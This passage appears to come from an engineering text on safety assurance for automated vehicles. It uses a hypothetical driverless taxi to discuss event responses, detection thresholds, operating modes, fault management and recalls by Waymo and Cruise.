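Most rows permit several actions because the right one depends on the surrounding traffic. A taxi can steer around a ladder in the road if the next lane is empty, and otherwise has to stop. The school bus row deliberately permits few actions, so a tester can fail any car that passes the bus. The pedestrian row also permits few, but this is more debatable. If somebody steps out too close for the taxi to stop, swerving into an empty lane may be the only way to avoid hitting them, and the table does not list swerving.

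The row for a person directing traffic is almost too vague to test. An officer may want the taxi to stop at a green light, drive through a red one or turn off its planned route. Thorn and colleagues stress that the whole mapping is illustrative, so the company would have to split this row into separate events, such as a raised palm, a beckoning hand and a pointed arm, and specify a response to each.

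The mapping also assumes that the vehicle has detected the event correctly. The detection method is open, and Thorn and colleagues mention cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light), radio messages from other vehicles, and maps.

### People, motionless objects and operators

Thorn and colleagues list a pedestrian walking along the pavement as an event but give no response to it. Koopman and Fratrik's *Event Detection Considerations for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) starts with such a pedestrian, who may be waiting for a bus or about to walk in front of the car. The system can't tell which from detection alone. It has to classify what it has found, because pedestrians, unlike bushes, tend to walk into the road, and then predict what will happen next, perhaps as a set of probabilities.

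Some of the people on Koopman and Fratrik's lists break rules. They cross far from any junction, speed, slow down to stare at a crash, or walk while looking at a phone. In Pittsburgh, the first driver waiting at a red light sometimes turns left across the oncoming traffic as soon as the light turns green. An oncoming taxi has the right of way but will crash if it assumes the driver will yield. Waiting half a second after every green light would avoid this with little delay, but the engineers have to know about the custom before they can allow for it. The lists also include deliberate acts, from defiant jaywalking to attempted carjacking, where a system that always stops for people helps the attacker.

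Some people can't follow traffic rules at all, including young children and adults who are drunk or otherwise impaired. In January 2026, a Waymo driverless taxi struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA (2026), the child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV during school drop-off, and Waymo reported minor injuries. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. Listing "parked cars beside a school at drop-off time" could make the taxi slow down before a child is in view, whereas listing only "child crossing" gives it nothing to respond to until then.

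An object's failure to move when the system predicts it will is also an event. Koopman gives the example of a dinosaur figure from a public art display in Pittsburgh, which stands at the roadside and never crosses. A taxi that yields to it could wait indefinitely. It is more dangerous for the taxi to proceed because of a wrong prediction. If it joins the main road because it predicts that a lorry ahead will pull away, and the lorry stays where it is, the taxi ends up stopped in fast traffic.

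Koopman and Fratrik treat the system's operators as another source of events. Their list includes selecting a mode, taking over, cancelling or redirecting a trip, responding late, supervising several vehicles at once and losing communication with the vehicle. The suburban taxi has no driver, but it has an operations centre. Suppose the taxi sends a picture of a blocked street and asks whether it may pass, and a busy operator answers "yes" nine seconds later. By then a child may have walked into the gap. The company should list "late answer" as an event, and the taxi should check the scene again before acting on one.

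### False alarms and missed objects

Two kinds of error affect every entry on the list. A false positive occurs when the system detects something that isn't there or doesn't matter, and a false negative occurs when it fails to detect something that matters. Koopman and Fratrik give a bouncing drink can, a dust cloud and falling leaves as examples of false positives. Their example of false negatives is the well-publicised crashes of partially automated cars into stationary vehicles.

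A detector typically gives each candidate object a score, and the vehicle brakes if the score is above a threshold the designers choose. Suppose the taxi company tests its detector on 1,000 real obstacles and 100,000 harmless things, with these invented results.

| Threshold for braking | Real obstacles missed | Harmless things that cause braking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 60 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 400 |
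| 0.2 | 2 | 5,000 |

Lowering the threshold helps the taxi detect real obstacles that produce weak evidence, such as a pedestrian in a dark coat, but leaves and dust produce weak evidence too. Harmless objects also far outnumber dangerous ones. If the taxi passes 10,000 harmless objects a day, it will brake needlessly about twice a day at a threshold of 0.9, 40 times at 0.5 and 500 times at 0.2. If it brakes hard for a leaf on the main road, the car behind may hit the taxi.

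If the score is a reliable probability p that the obstacle is real, a simple calculation gives the best threshold. Let M be the harm from failing to brake for a real obstacle and F the harm from braking for nothing. The expected harm of carrying on is p × M, and the expected harm of braking is (1 − p) × F. Braking is better when

p > F / (F + M)

If missing a pedestrian is 99 times as bad as braking for nothing, the taxi should brake whenever the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 1%. If a car is close behind at 80 km/h, braking for nothing is worse, so the threshold is higher. In practice, the system's scores are rarely accurate probabilities, particularly for objects that were scarce in the training data, which matter most here.

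The trade-off holds only for a given detector and given data. Better training or a second sensor can reduce both errors, and a dirty or misaligned sensor can increase both. The software can also wait for several camera frames to agree before it brakes, but at 80 km/h the taxi travels almost seven metres during a delay of three tenths of a second. A graded response often helps more. The taxi can ease off the accelerator on weak evidence, which does little harm if the object turns out to be a leaf, and brake hard only on strong evidence.

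### A catalogue of hazards from dashcams

Koopman and Fratrik end their lists by asking readers what is missing. In *Systematizing the Unusual*, Czarnecki (2026) looks for missing items in recordings that the public has posted online. People tend to upload unusual trips, whereas the large public datasets of automated driving contain mostly uneventful ones.

Czarnecki began with a desk exercise, combining each item in a structured vocabulary of the road environment with guidewords such as "unsecured", "malfunctioning", "illegal" and "exploding", and discarding the pairs that made no sense. GPT-4 and GPT-5 helped to suggest candidates. "Exploding" and "manhole" is a realistic pair, since New York's fire department sent crews to nearly 4,000 manhole explosions between 2009 and 2018.

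For each hazard, Czarnecki then searched for public videos and images, checked that they were authentic, and annotated what happened and when. The recordings often showed hazards or objects missing from the vocabulary, and Czarnecki included these in the next round. The catalogue now holds 347 hazardous conditions, with 893 videos and 344 images, mostly from the United States and Canada. About 100 of the conditions came from the first desk exercise and the rest from the recordings.

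That ratio doesn't prove that footage is better than expertise, since a longer desk exercise would presumably have found more conditions. The conditions also overlap. In one video from Burlington, Ontario, a lorry's tyre bursts on a motorway, and the annotations list eleven hazardous conditions in less than four seconds. An expert might write only "tyre blowout", but the video also shows dust hiding the road, parts flying off, the lorry veering out of control across the median, and other drivers swerving. A car that recognises only the burst tyre has several more events to deal with almost at once. Footage can also reveal early signs, such as the smoke that sometimes rises from a manhole's vents for minutes before an explosion, which gives a taxi time to keep its distance.

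The catalogue gives little indication of how common each condition is, because it depends on what people film and post online. Videos of people riding on the outside of moving cars are easy to find, for example, but very few show an earthquake filmed from a bridge. Most recordings also show human drivers, so the catalogue probably under-represents hazards specific to driverless cars. Czarnecki suggests that an automated vehicle should handle a condition at least as safely as a skilful, alert human driver if the condition is reasonably foreseeable and such a driver could cope with it. The taxi company could use that test to cut the 347 conditions down to those it has to plan for. It would still have to find out how well its cars recognise those conditions, and Czarnecki leaves benchmarks for this to future work.

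### Waymo cars that moved off beside school buses

The system may fail to detect a listed event, misinterpret what it means or what will follow, or choose the wrong response. Engineers need to separate these failures because the remedy for one may not fix another, as two Waymo recalls show.

An American school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop arm while children get on or off, and other drivers generally have to stop. In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because some had driven past buses showing these signals. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars stopped or began to stop for the bus, then drove on before it had turned off its lights or withdrawn the arm. In the earliest known case, on 22 September 2025, a car slowed to 5 mph and then drove on with the arm still out.

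In the cases Waymo describes, the cars had begun the correct response, so detection had worked. The software also had a feature for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This feature had caused no such trouble before a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicted the intentions of other road users. After the release, the system sometimes misinterpreted the situation and inferred that the taxi was holding up the school bus or another priority vehicle. The response also failed, because the software ranked getting out of the way above staying put. This ranking had been harmless before the release only because the predictions rarely triggered it.

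To fix this, Waymo changed the ranking so that clearing a path no longer outweighs staying stopped for a school bus. The company installed the update between 5 and 17 November and also made other improvements around school buses. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions linked to the behaviour.

The incident that prompted the federal investigation fits this account less well. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes a Waymo car that came out of a side street on the right of a stopped bus, crossed in front of it near children who were getting off, turned left around it and drove past the stop arm on the other side. The car may have had a poor view of the arm from the side street, so a detection failure is possible. NHTSA asked how Waymo detects and classifies stopped school buses, what criteria allow the car or a remote assistant to proceed, and what paths the system predicted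 for people nearby. An investigator could use the answers to distinguish the three kinds of failure.

NHTSA also defined the event in more detail than the response table does. Its investigation covers passing a bus that is preparing to load, is loading or unloading, or is just finishing, as well as passing at any time with the arm extended. "School bus stopped" is a sequence of stages, and a car that responds correctly to one stage can still respond wrongly to the next.

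School officials in Austin, Texas, pointed to at least three incidents after the update (The Washington Times, 2025). In one Austin case, a car passed the bus while a student was still in the road, according to a school district letter quoted in Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, began investigating an incident of 12 January 2026 and similar ones in Austin. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

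Although most of the incidents came after the update, their rate could still have fallen sharply. Only eight weeks separate the first known event from the end of the update, while nearly a year passed between the update and the inquiry. But if the wrong ranking had been the only cause, correcting it should have left almost no incidents. More likely, cars were passing buses for several reasons and the recall addressed one of them.

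### An officer the car could no longer see

In November 2026 Waymo issued two recalls on the same day, one over how its cars respond to people directing traffic and the other over closed freeway lanes. Each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). According to NHTSA's notice, as reported in 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), cars with software older than the release of 17 September 2026 might stop for an officer's hand signal and then fail to stay stopped, which could take them into a junction without permission.

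The recall came after a collision. Claims Journal reported that a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, and then something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, about two weeks before it announced the recall.

The car's initial stop shows that it had detected the officer and interpreted the signal correctly. The most likely failure came afterwards, in interpretation. The software seems to have stopped applying the instruction once the officer was out of view, although an order to stop remains in force until somebody lifts it. Losing sight of a person behind a van isn't a detection error in the usual sense, because changing the detection threshold wouldn't make the person visible to the camera. Given the mistake in interpretation, driving on was a reasonable response to what looked like an ordinary junction. This is an inference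 from the order of events, and a fault in how the software ranked its responses could have produced the same movement.

A better detector would have done little to prevent this. The system needs to store the instruction, and its designers need to decide how long to keep it and who can cancel it. Koopman and Fratrik's list also includes civilians who direct traffic, such as a passer-by waving cars around a crash, and they make the problem harder. The taxi must obey a raised hand even if the person isn't in uniform, but it should require stronger evidence before it follows a stranger's wave through a red light.

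### Deciding when a response ends

In both recalls, cars began the right response but ended it too early. The tables by Thorn and colleagues pair an event with "yield, stop" but do not state when the vehicle may move again. A tester who follows them literally could approve a car that stops for a school bus and drives off ten seconds later while children are still crossing. The taxi company's entries need two more columns.

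| Event | Response | What ends it | If the taxi loses sight of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School bus with lights flashing or stop arm out | Stop and stay stopped | Lights off, arm withdrawn, no child in the road | Stay stopped |
| Officer signals "stop" | Stop before the junction | An officer waves the taxi on, or officers hand control back to the lights | Stay stopped and alert the operations centre |
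| Parked cars beside the school at drop-off time | Slow to 15 km/h | The taxi has passed the last parked car | Keep to 15 km/h |
| Operator answers a request to pass | Check the scene again, then pass if clear | The taxi has passed, or the scene has changed | Ask again |

Under these entries, if the officer gets into a patrol car and leaves, the taxi will block the junction until the operations centre intervenes. An ambulance may also come up behind a taxi that is waiting for a school bus, the kind of conflict Waymo's feature for priority vehicles was presumably meant to resolve. Two rows of the table then apply at once, so the company has to rank them in advance. It could let the taxi pull towards the kerb to make room but forbid it to pass the bus, provided the taxi can pull aside safely with children nearby.

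## Listing what the system itself does

The third part of the declaration, system behaviour, covers the actions the taxi starts itself, its operating modes and the changes between those modes. For example, the taxi would join the main road to reach the railway station even if the roads were empty, whereas it stops for a school bus in response to something outside it.

The difference matters because the taxi can usually choose when to start its own actions. If there is no gap in the traffic on the main road, it can wait or take another street, but it can't choose when a child runs out from behind a van. An entry for a manoeuvre therefore needs to state where the taxi may attempt it and how the taxi can abandon it partway through.

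### Manoeuvres and missions

The federal test framework that first set out the four parts has a working list of 19 manoeuvres, including parking, keeping to the centre of a lane, merging, roundabouts and U-turns. The company's list would be more specific and might include joining the main road, turning across oncoming traffic, crossing the narrow bridge, making a three-point turn in a dead end and reversing into a depot bay. The three-point turn is the hardest of these to abandon, because halfway through it the taxi is across the road. The taxi should check for approaching traffic before starting the turn, and the company should forbid the manoeuvre on the main road.

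The framework focuses on actions that last about one to ten seconds. It mostly leaves out trip planning, because planning a trip is not part of the driving task. This would be a serious gap for the taxi, since an error in the route planner could send it to a level crossing that nobody designed or tested it to handle. Route choice therefore belongs on the list wherever safety depends on it.

SAE International's *Ontology and Lexicon for Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicle Behaviors and Maneuvers* (2023) provides standard terms only for how a vehicle moves in routine operation. Koopman and Fratrik use a broader category that also covers the mission's length and profile, including whether the vehicle runs empty and whether it switches to a second, shorter mission to reach safety after a malfunction.

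Mission length matters because the chance of a breakdown grows with time. Suppose a taxi's backup computer has died and its main computer fails on average once in 10,000 hours. The chance that the main computer fails within t hours is

P = 1 − e^(−t/10,000)

This is about 1 in 830 for a 12-hour shift and 1 in 200,000 for a three-minute drive to a lay-by. The company might accept driving to the lay-by without a backup, but not finishing the shift without one.

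When a taxi runs empty, no passengers are at risk, but nobody is aboard to notice a burning smell or a door that hasn't closed. Koopman and Fratrik also list changes of owner and relocation. If the company sells ten taxis to an operator in another town, the software may stay the same while the mission lengths, depots and technicians change.

### Drawing the modes

Koopman and Fratrik name eleven operating modes, several of which are easy to forget because the vehicle isn't driving itself. During maintenance, a technician may have a hand beside a wheel when the dispatch software assigns a trip. On a transporter lorry, the taxi's satellite receiver registers 80 km/h while its wheels aren't turning. After a crash, firefighters need to know that the car will not move. Waymo's trouble with school buses shows why validating an update should be a separate mode.

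Six modes are enough for a first diagram of the taxi:

- **Maintenance:** cleaning, charging, repairs and software updates, with the drive motor locked.
- **Self-test:** checks of the sensors, brakes, steering and software before a shift.
- **Automated driving:** the ADS drives, with or without passengers.
- **Fault response:** the taxi brings itself to a stop after a fault, on reaching a limitation or on ODD exit.
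- **Post-crash hold:** the taxi stays still with its brakes on.
- **Human-directed operation:** a technician drives.

An engineer draws each mode as a box and each permitted change as an arrow. Every arrow needs an exit condition for the old mode, an entry condition for the new one and somebody or something responsible for the change. If the taxi meets the exit condition but not the entry condition, it stays in the old mode.

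| Change of mode | Exit condition | Entry condition | Responsible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maintenance → self-test | Work finished | Nobody touching the taxi | Technician |
| Self-test → automated driving | All checks passed | Approved software, conditions inside the ODD | Dispatcher |
| Self-test → maintenance | A check failed | Taxi stationary in the depot | ADS |
| Automated driving → maintenance | Shift over | Taxi parked in a depot bay | Technician |
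| Automated driving → fault response | None | Fault, limitation or ODD exit detected | ADS |
| Automated driving or fault response → post-crash hold | None | Contact detected or suspected | ADS |
| Fault response → automated driving | Taxi parked, no fault found | Conditions back inside the ODD | Operations centre |
| Fault response → human-directed operation | Taxi parked | Technician at the controls | Technician |
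| Post-crash hold → human-directed operation | Emergency services have released the taxi | Technician has looked underneath and is at the controls | Technician |
| Human-directed operation → maintenance | Taxi back at the depot | Taxi parked in a bay | Technician |

The changes into fault response and post-crash hold have no exit condition because the taxi must be able to make them at any moment. No arrow leads from post-crash hold back to automated driving, so the software can't end the hold by itself.

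The engineer then asks what happens if each trigger is wrong.

| Change of mode | If it happens when it shouldn't | If it doesn't happen when it should |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maintenance → self-test | Steering moves under a technician's hands | Taxi stands idle |
| Self-test → automated driving | Defective taxi carries passengers | Taxi stands idle |
| Self-test → maintenance | Sound taxi misses a shift | Defective taxi stays available |
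| Automated driving → maintenance | Motor locks in traffic | Taxi accepts a trip while somebody cleans it |
| Automated driving → fault response | Needless stop, perhaps on the main road | Taxi drives on with a fault |
| Automated driving or fault response → post-crash hold | Taxi blocks a lane because of a pothole | Taxi drives over an injured person |
| Fault response → automated driving | Taxi drives back into a storm | Passengers wait at the roadside |
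| Fault response → human-directed operation | Software gives up control with nobody driving | Technician can't move the taxi |
| Post-crash hold → human-directed operation | Taxi drags a trapped person | Taxi obstructs the rescue |
| Human-directed operation → maintenance | Motor locks in traffic | Taxi can move in the workshop |

In some rows, one of the possible errors only costs money, so the company can require more evidence before the dangerous change. For example, a dispatcher who is unsure about a self-test keeps the taxi in the depot. The changes around a crash are harder, because a taxi stopped in a lane at night can cause a second collision and a taxi that moves can kill somebody underneath it.

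### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

A driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, made the second of these errors in San Francisco. Another car had thrown a pedestrian into its path. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while pulling over. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) released both reports, the technical one with heavy redactions. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their timelines. Times in the table are measured from when the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

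| Time | What happened | Speed of the Cruise car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −7.9 s | Pedestrian enters the crosswalk against the signal | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 s | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and soon pauses in the next one | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 s | A Nissan in that lane hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 s | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
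| 0 s | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 s | The car stops, with her underneath | 0 mph |
| 1.83 s | It moves off to pull over | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 s | Mismatched wheel speeds trigger a mode for malfunctions | Slowing |
| 8.8 s | Final stop | 0 mph |

Exponent concluded that the car may not have been able to avoid hitting her. Exponent also calculated that braking at the instant she landed would have prevented contact, a point Koopman emphasises. That dispute is about event response, whereas the car dragged her because it changed mode.

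After a collision, the software either kept the car still or pulled it over out of traffic, depending on who or what else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed, according to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023). To locate the impact, the software used the position it had tracked just before contact. By then the pedestrian was so low and close that the relevant lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car, recorded a side impact and chose to pull over.

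Even that choice should have left the car where it was, because it was already in the outermost lane. But its map misplaced the lane's edge, so the software searched for a better spot. If the software had correctly judged either the impact or the lane, the car would probably have stayed still.

When choosing a response, the software treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person, according to the analysis Cruise published. Better recognition of pedestrians would therefore not have changed the outcome. The software had allowed for the possibility that the car had hit somebody, but it misjudged where that person was, so the car moved off. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so in the terms used here the cause was largely a limitation. A tester who checked only whether the car could pull over smoothly might well have passed it.

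Cruise's remote assistance staff, who could have intervened, connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car had already started to pull over by the time a three-second video reached their screens (Fortune, 2024). It had stood still for about a twentieth of a second before pulling over. The malfunction mode then stopped the car because its wheels were turning at different speeds, though the software still had not recognised that a person was underneath. Without that second change of mode, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

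Koopman suggests that the design may have reflected criticism of earlier incidents in which stranded robotaxis blocked traffic. Pulling over does reduce risk after many minor bumps. Let p be the probability that somebody is under the car or in its way, D the harm from moving in that case, and S the expected harm from staying put until more information arrives. Moving is better only if

p × D < S

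S is small during a 30-second wait on a city street, and an operator can use that time to look at the cameras and revise p. S is larger on the suburban taxi's 80 km/h main road, so the company might let the operations centre move a taxi to the shoulder before a technician arrives. The centre should first account for everyone nearby. Koopman would require the position of every vulnerable road user to be known before any movement, including anyone who might be under the vehicle. If the cameras can't show the space underneath, the taxi must stay where it is.

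### What followed for Cruise and for the rules

Cruise recalled the collision software in 950 vehicles and updated it so that the car would have stayed still in the same situation. In an earlier filing, its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise estimated the risk of another collision that might cause serious injury at one in every 10 million to 100 million miles. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover 10 million miles in about 15 weeks and 100 million in under three years.

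Cruise's handling of the aftermath did at least as much damage as the crash. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the day after the crash, according to Cruise. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials that day. Cruise staff played or tried to play the full video, often over a poor connection, but did not point out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that they meant to mislead anyone. But the firm did not interview the regulators, and Smith (2024) points out that its clients included both Cruise and General Motors.

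Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). General Motors announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi business.

The suspension and the recall applied to one company and created no general rule on how long a driverless car must stay still after a collision or who may let it move again. Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote assistance even when the car is blocking traffic, and an immediate call to the emergency services if staff suspect an injury. A bystander made that call in San Francisco. An approval authority could require a developer to show the wait and the call in its state diagram.

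### When an action belongs on two lists

The taxi is performing its own manoeuvre if it changes lane to reach its next turn, but responding to an event if it does so to avoid a ladder in the road. The federal framework has the same overlap, since it lists avoiding obstacles as a manoeuvre and changing lane as a response. Asking whether the taxi would do the same on an empty road settles most cases. It doesn't settle overtaking a slow tractor, which the taxi chooses to do but would have no reason to do if the tractor weren't there.

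It is more useful for an assessor to enter the lane change once, list everything that can trigger it, and test it separately for each trigger than to spend long on the label. The steering may be identical, but a taxi that misses its turn can go round the block, while one approaching a ladder in its lane has to change lane or stop before reaching it. The test for the turn should therefore check that the taxi gives up the lane change when there is no gap, and the test for the ladder that it leaves itself room to brake.

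The assessor should also compare the list of manoeuvres with the list of events. Every response to an event must be a manoeuvre the company has specified, and every manoeuvre needs a list of events that interrupt it. Cruise's pullover was a manoeuvre, a response to a collision and part of a change of mode. An assessor who began with the manoeuvre would have asked whether the car could reach the kerb, but might not have asked whether it should move at all with a person lying in front of it.

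## Planning for limitations, faults and fault responses

Fault management, the fourth part of the declaration, covers what the taxi can't do, what can go wrong with it, and how it responds to each. One limitation is that the cameras can't pick out a dark coat in very poor light. If a passing lorry splashes mud over a lens, the camera has a fault until somebody cleans it. Slowing down and leaving the road is a fault response that the taxi may need in either situation.

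### Telling a limitation from a fault

Limitations and faults need different remedies. Engineers can guard against faults with a tougher component, a spare, or a check that detects damage. A spare doesn't help with a limitation. If a self-driving taxi's camera doesn't work in the dark, a second identical camera won't either, so the company has to add a different kind of sensor, lower the taxi's speed or keep it off unlit streets.

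The car industry has separate standards for faults and limitations. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, a field known as safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). In *Approach for Deriving Scenarios for Safety of the Intended Functionality*, Rau, Becker and Brewer give the example of an automated car on a highway in good weather, well inside its intended domain, that meets more glare than its camera can handle. Engineers who looked only for malfunctions would miss this hazard. ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver misunderstanding what the system can do, but not deliberate abuse.

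Dirt on a sensor can be classed as either a limitation or a fault. Thorn and colleagues list mud among the ways a sensor can fail, while Rau and colleagues include snow stuck to a radar in a scenario for a system without faults. Mud isn't an electronic malfunction, so the team working to ISO 26262 may leave it to the SOTIF team, which may assume that the diagnostic software handles it. Here mud counts as a fault because cleaning restores the sensor, but either label would work as long as one team is responsible for it.

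Limitations are harder to list than faults because there is no broken part to start from. Rau and colleagues begin with a hazard, such as leaving the lane, and separately work out what could exceed the physical limits of the sensors or mislead the algorithms. They then look for road conditions that link the two. To do this, they extended Thorn and colleagues' environment taxonomy to 200 variables, using US fatal-crash records and guidance from the SOTIF standard. In one of the resulting scenarios, a car follows a right-hand bend on an unlit road where the lane markings are missing or hidden, and there is too little contrast for its camera to locate any other landmark.

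Of the 200 variables, 75 are lasting features such as bends and bridges, 75 are temporary conditions of normal driving, and 50 are threats such as a pedestrian darting out. The lasting features are the easiest to plan for because the taxi company can map them in advance. For example, it can mark an unlit bend and have the taxi slow down before reaching it, but it can't mark where a child will run into the road.

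### Tracing faults through the system

Planning for faults usually starts with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Engineers take one component at a time, list the ways it could fail, trace the causes and effects of each, rank the results and choose a remedy. Thorn and colleagues applied FMEA to the automated driving system, assuming that somebody had already done so for the ordinary parts of the car. They drew on their own experience and on reports from the driverless races organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency. They worked through the system in the order that data pass through it.

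| Stage | Example of a failure | Possible effect on the taxi |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensing and communication | Mud on the lidar, loss of the mobile signal | It misses a pedestrian or doesn't learn of a lane closure |
| Perception | Inaccurate estimate of its own position | It drives partly in the next lane |
| Navigation and control | A missing road link in the map | It gets stuck or plans an unsafe turn |
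| Interface with people | A dead screen or speaker | Somebody who should step in doesn't know it |

In a driverless taxi, the last row applies mainly to the screens in the operations centre.

Many of these failures involve data that are missing, poor or late. Late data can be dangerous even when they are accurate. If a radar reading reaches the planning software half a second late while the taxi is doing 80 km/h, a parked car is 11 metres closer than the reading indicates. A lasting loss of data may do more harm than a brief one, but the system usually detects it quickly, whereas an intermittent cable fault on rough roads may go undetected for weeks. Small errors also tend to grow from one stage in the table to the next. A weak lidar return can lead to an undetected car, and then to a planned path that runs into it. Thorn and colleagues suggest that each stage pass on a measure of confidence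 with its output, so that later stages can react before the error causes a collision.

To rank the failures, they score each from 0 to 10 for occurrence (O), severity (S) and detectability (D), and combine the scores into a risk priority number:

RPN = O × S / D

The lidar row in the sample worksheet is blank, so the scores here are invented. The component is the taxi's lidar, and its function is to measure the distance to obstacles. The failure is mud on its window, the cause is spray from lorries, and the effect is that the taxi detects a pedestrian late or not at all. This happens often on wet days (O = 8), could kill somebody (S = 9), and is fairly hard for the system to detect because the lidar keeps delivering data (D = 3). The risk priority number is 8 × 9 / 3 = 24. Suppose the company adds a washer and a check that counts how many laser pulses come back. If the check raises detectability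 to 8, the risk priority number falls to 9, before counting any reduction in mud from the washer. Testers can then inject the fault to find out whether the score of 8 is justified.

Engineers using FMEA normally multiply the three scores instead of dividing, because their detectability score is reversed, with 10 meaning that the fault is almost impossible to detect. The next table compares the two methods for three lidar faults, using 11 − D as the reversed score.

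| Lidar fault | O | S | D | O × S / D | O × S × (11 − D) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mud on the window | 8 | 9 | 3 | 24 | 576 |
| Bent mount, so the beam points slightly off | 4 | 9 | 1 | 36 | 360 |
| Power cable unplugged | 2 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 36 |

The two formulas rank different faults first. Division gives hidden faults much more weight, because lowering detectability from 3 to 1 triples the result but raises the reversed score only from 8 to 10. Mixing the conventions is worse, because an engineer who multiplied by the original D would get 162 for the unplugged cable and 36 for the bent mount, and would spend the budget on a fault that the taxi detects immediately.

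Starting the scale at 0 also leaves the most insidious faults without a score, because the formula divides by zero when the system can't detect a fault at all. The scores are rough judgements, and a severity of 8 isn't twice as bad as a 4 in any measurable sense. Thorn and colleagues assigned theirs by discussion and were more interested in the kinds of failure than in the ranking. The numbers are good enough for deciding what to discuss first, but not for establishing that a risk is acceptable.

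### Choosing where to stop

When a fault is too serious for the taxi to keep driving, the taxi needs a fail-safe response, which brings it to a minimal risk condition in a controlled way. Thorn and colleagues consider handing control to a person, stopping in the lane, and leaving the lane to park. The suburban taxi has nobody to hand control to, so only the last two options are available to it.

Engineers and policymakers disagree about stopping in the lane as a response to a fault. It takes little time and few working parts, but a stationary car is an obstacle. Thorn and colleagues regard it as relatively safe on a slow city street with good visibility, but doubtful just past a blind curve on a fast rural road. For example, if a taxi stops just past a bend, the next driver might have 60 metres' warning. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react could stop in time from about 73 km/h on a dry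 road, braking at 7 m/s², but only from about 60 km/h on a wet one, braking at 4 m/s².

| Speed of the next driver | Distance needed, dry | Distance needed, wet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 km/h | 17 m | 21 m |
| 80 km/h | 69 m | 95 m |

On a residential street the driver stops with 39 metres to spare even in the wet, but on the main road the driver hits the taxi, wet or dry, unless there is room to swerve.

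Still, leaving the lane isn't always the right response. A car in the middle lane of a wide freeway has to cross traffic to reach the shoulder, and if it has lost the sensors that cover its sides, it may be safer to stop where it is. There may also be no shoulder. The Cruise pullover showed that when somebody is underneath the car, moving off can do more harm than blocking a lane.

The company therefore needs a ranked list of responses for each type of road. On the main road, a taxi that can still monitor the lane beside it should drive to the next lay-by. If it can't monitor that lane, it should stop in its own lane, on a straight stretch if its brakes and remaining sensors allow it to reach one.

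### Carrying on with reduced capability

Many faults don't require an immediate stop. Thorn and colleagues call a response fail-operational if the system keeps driving, perhaps for a short time or with fewer abilities. A second computer can take over from a failed one, but it adds cost, weight and wiring. The software can also rely more heavily on the sensors that still work. For instance, if satellite positioning becomes erratic, the taxi can estimate its position from its wheel speeds and motion sensors. The error in this estimate grows with distance. If it grows by a metre every kilometre and the taxi has half a metre to spare in its lane, the taxi has 500 metres to find somewhere to stop.

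The taxi can also enter a degraded mode, with a lower top speed, a smaller operating environment, fewer manoeuvres or fewer events to handle. Driving slowly helps when a computer is overloaded, because the software has more time for each decision, but a slow car on a fast road is a hazard. Thorn and colleagues also mention dropping to a lower level of automation, which only helps if the taxi has a driver.

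Someone has to decide in advance which faults lead to which mode. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report on low-speed automated vehicles commissioned by Britain's Department for Transport, recommends a minimum equipment list, a term used in aviation. The list names the subsystems that must be free of faults for the vehicle to operate in a given mode. A developer can write several lists, each with its own operating domain and set of abilities. The lists for the taxi might begin like this.

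| Mode | Must be free of faults | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full service | All sensors, both computers, brakes, steering, mobile link | The whole declared environment |
| Slow streets | The same, except the forward radar | Residential streets, up to 30 km/h, no rain |
| Drive to a stopping place | One computer, brakes, steering, sensors facing forward and towards the kerb | Nearest lay-by or kerb space within three minutes |
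| Stop in lane | One computer, brakes | Straight ahead, hazard lights on |

The table shows a gap that a plain list of modes would not. If the forward radar fails on the main road, the taxi's remaining equipment is sufficient for the slow-streets mode, but the taxi isn't on a slow street. It first has to use the third mode to get off the main road, and the company has to check that the taxi can reach a stopping place within three minutes from any point on that road.

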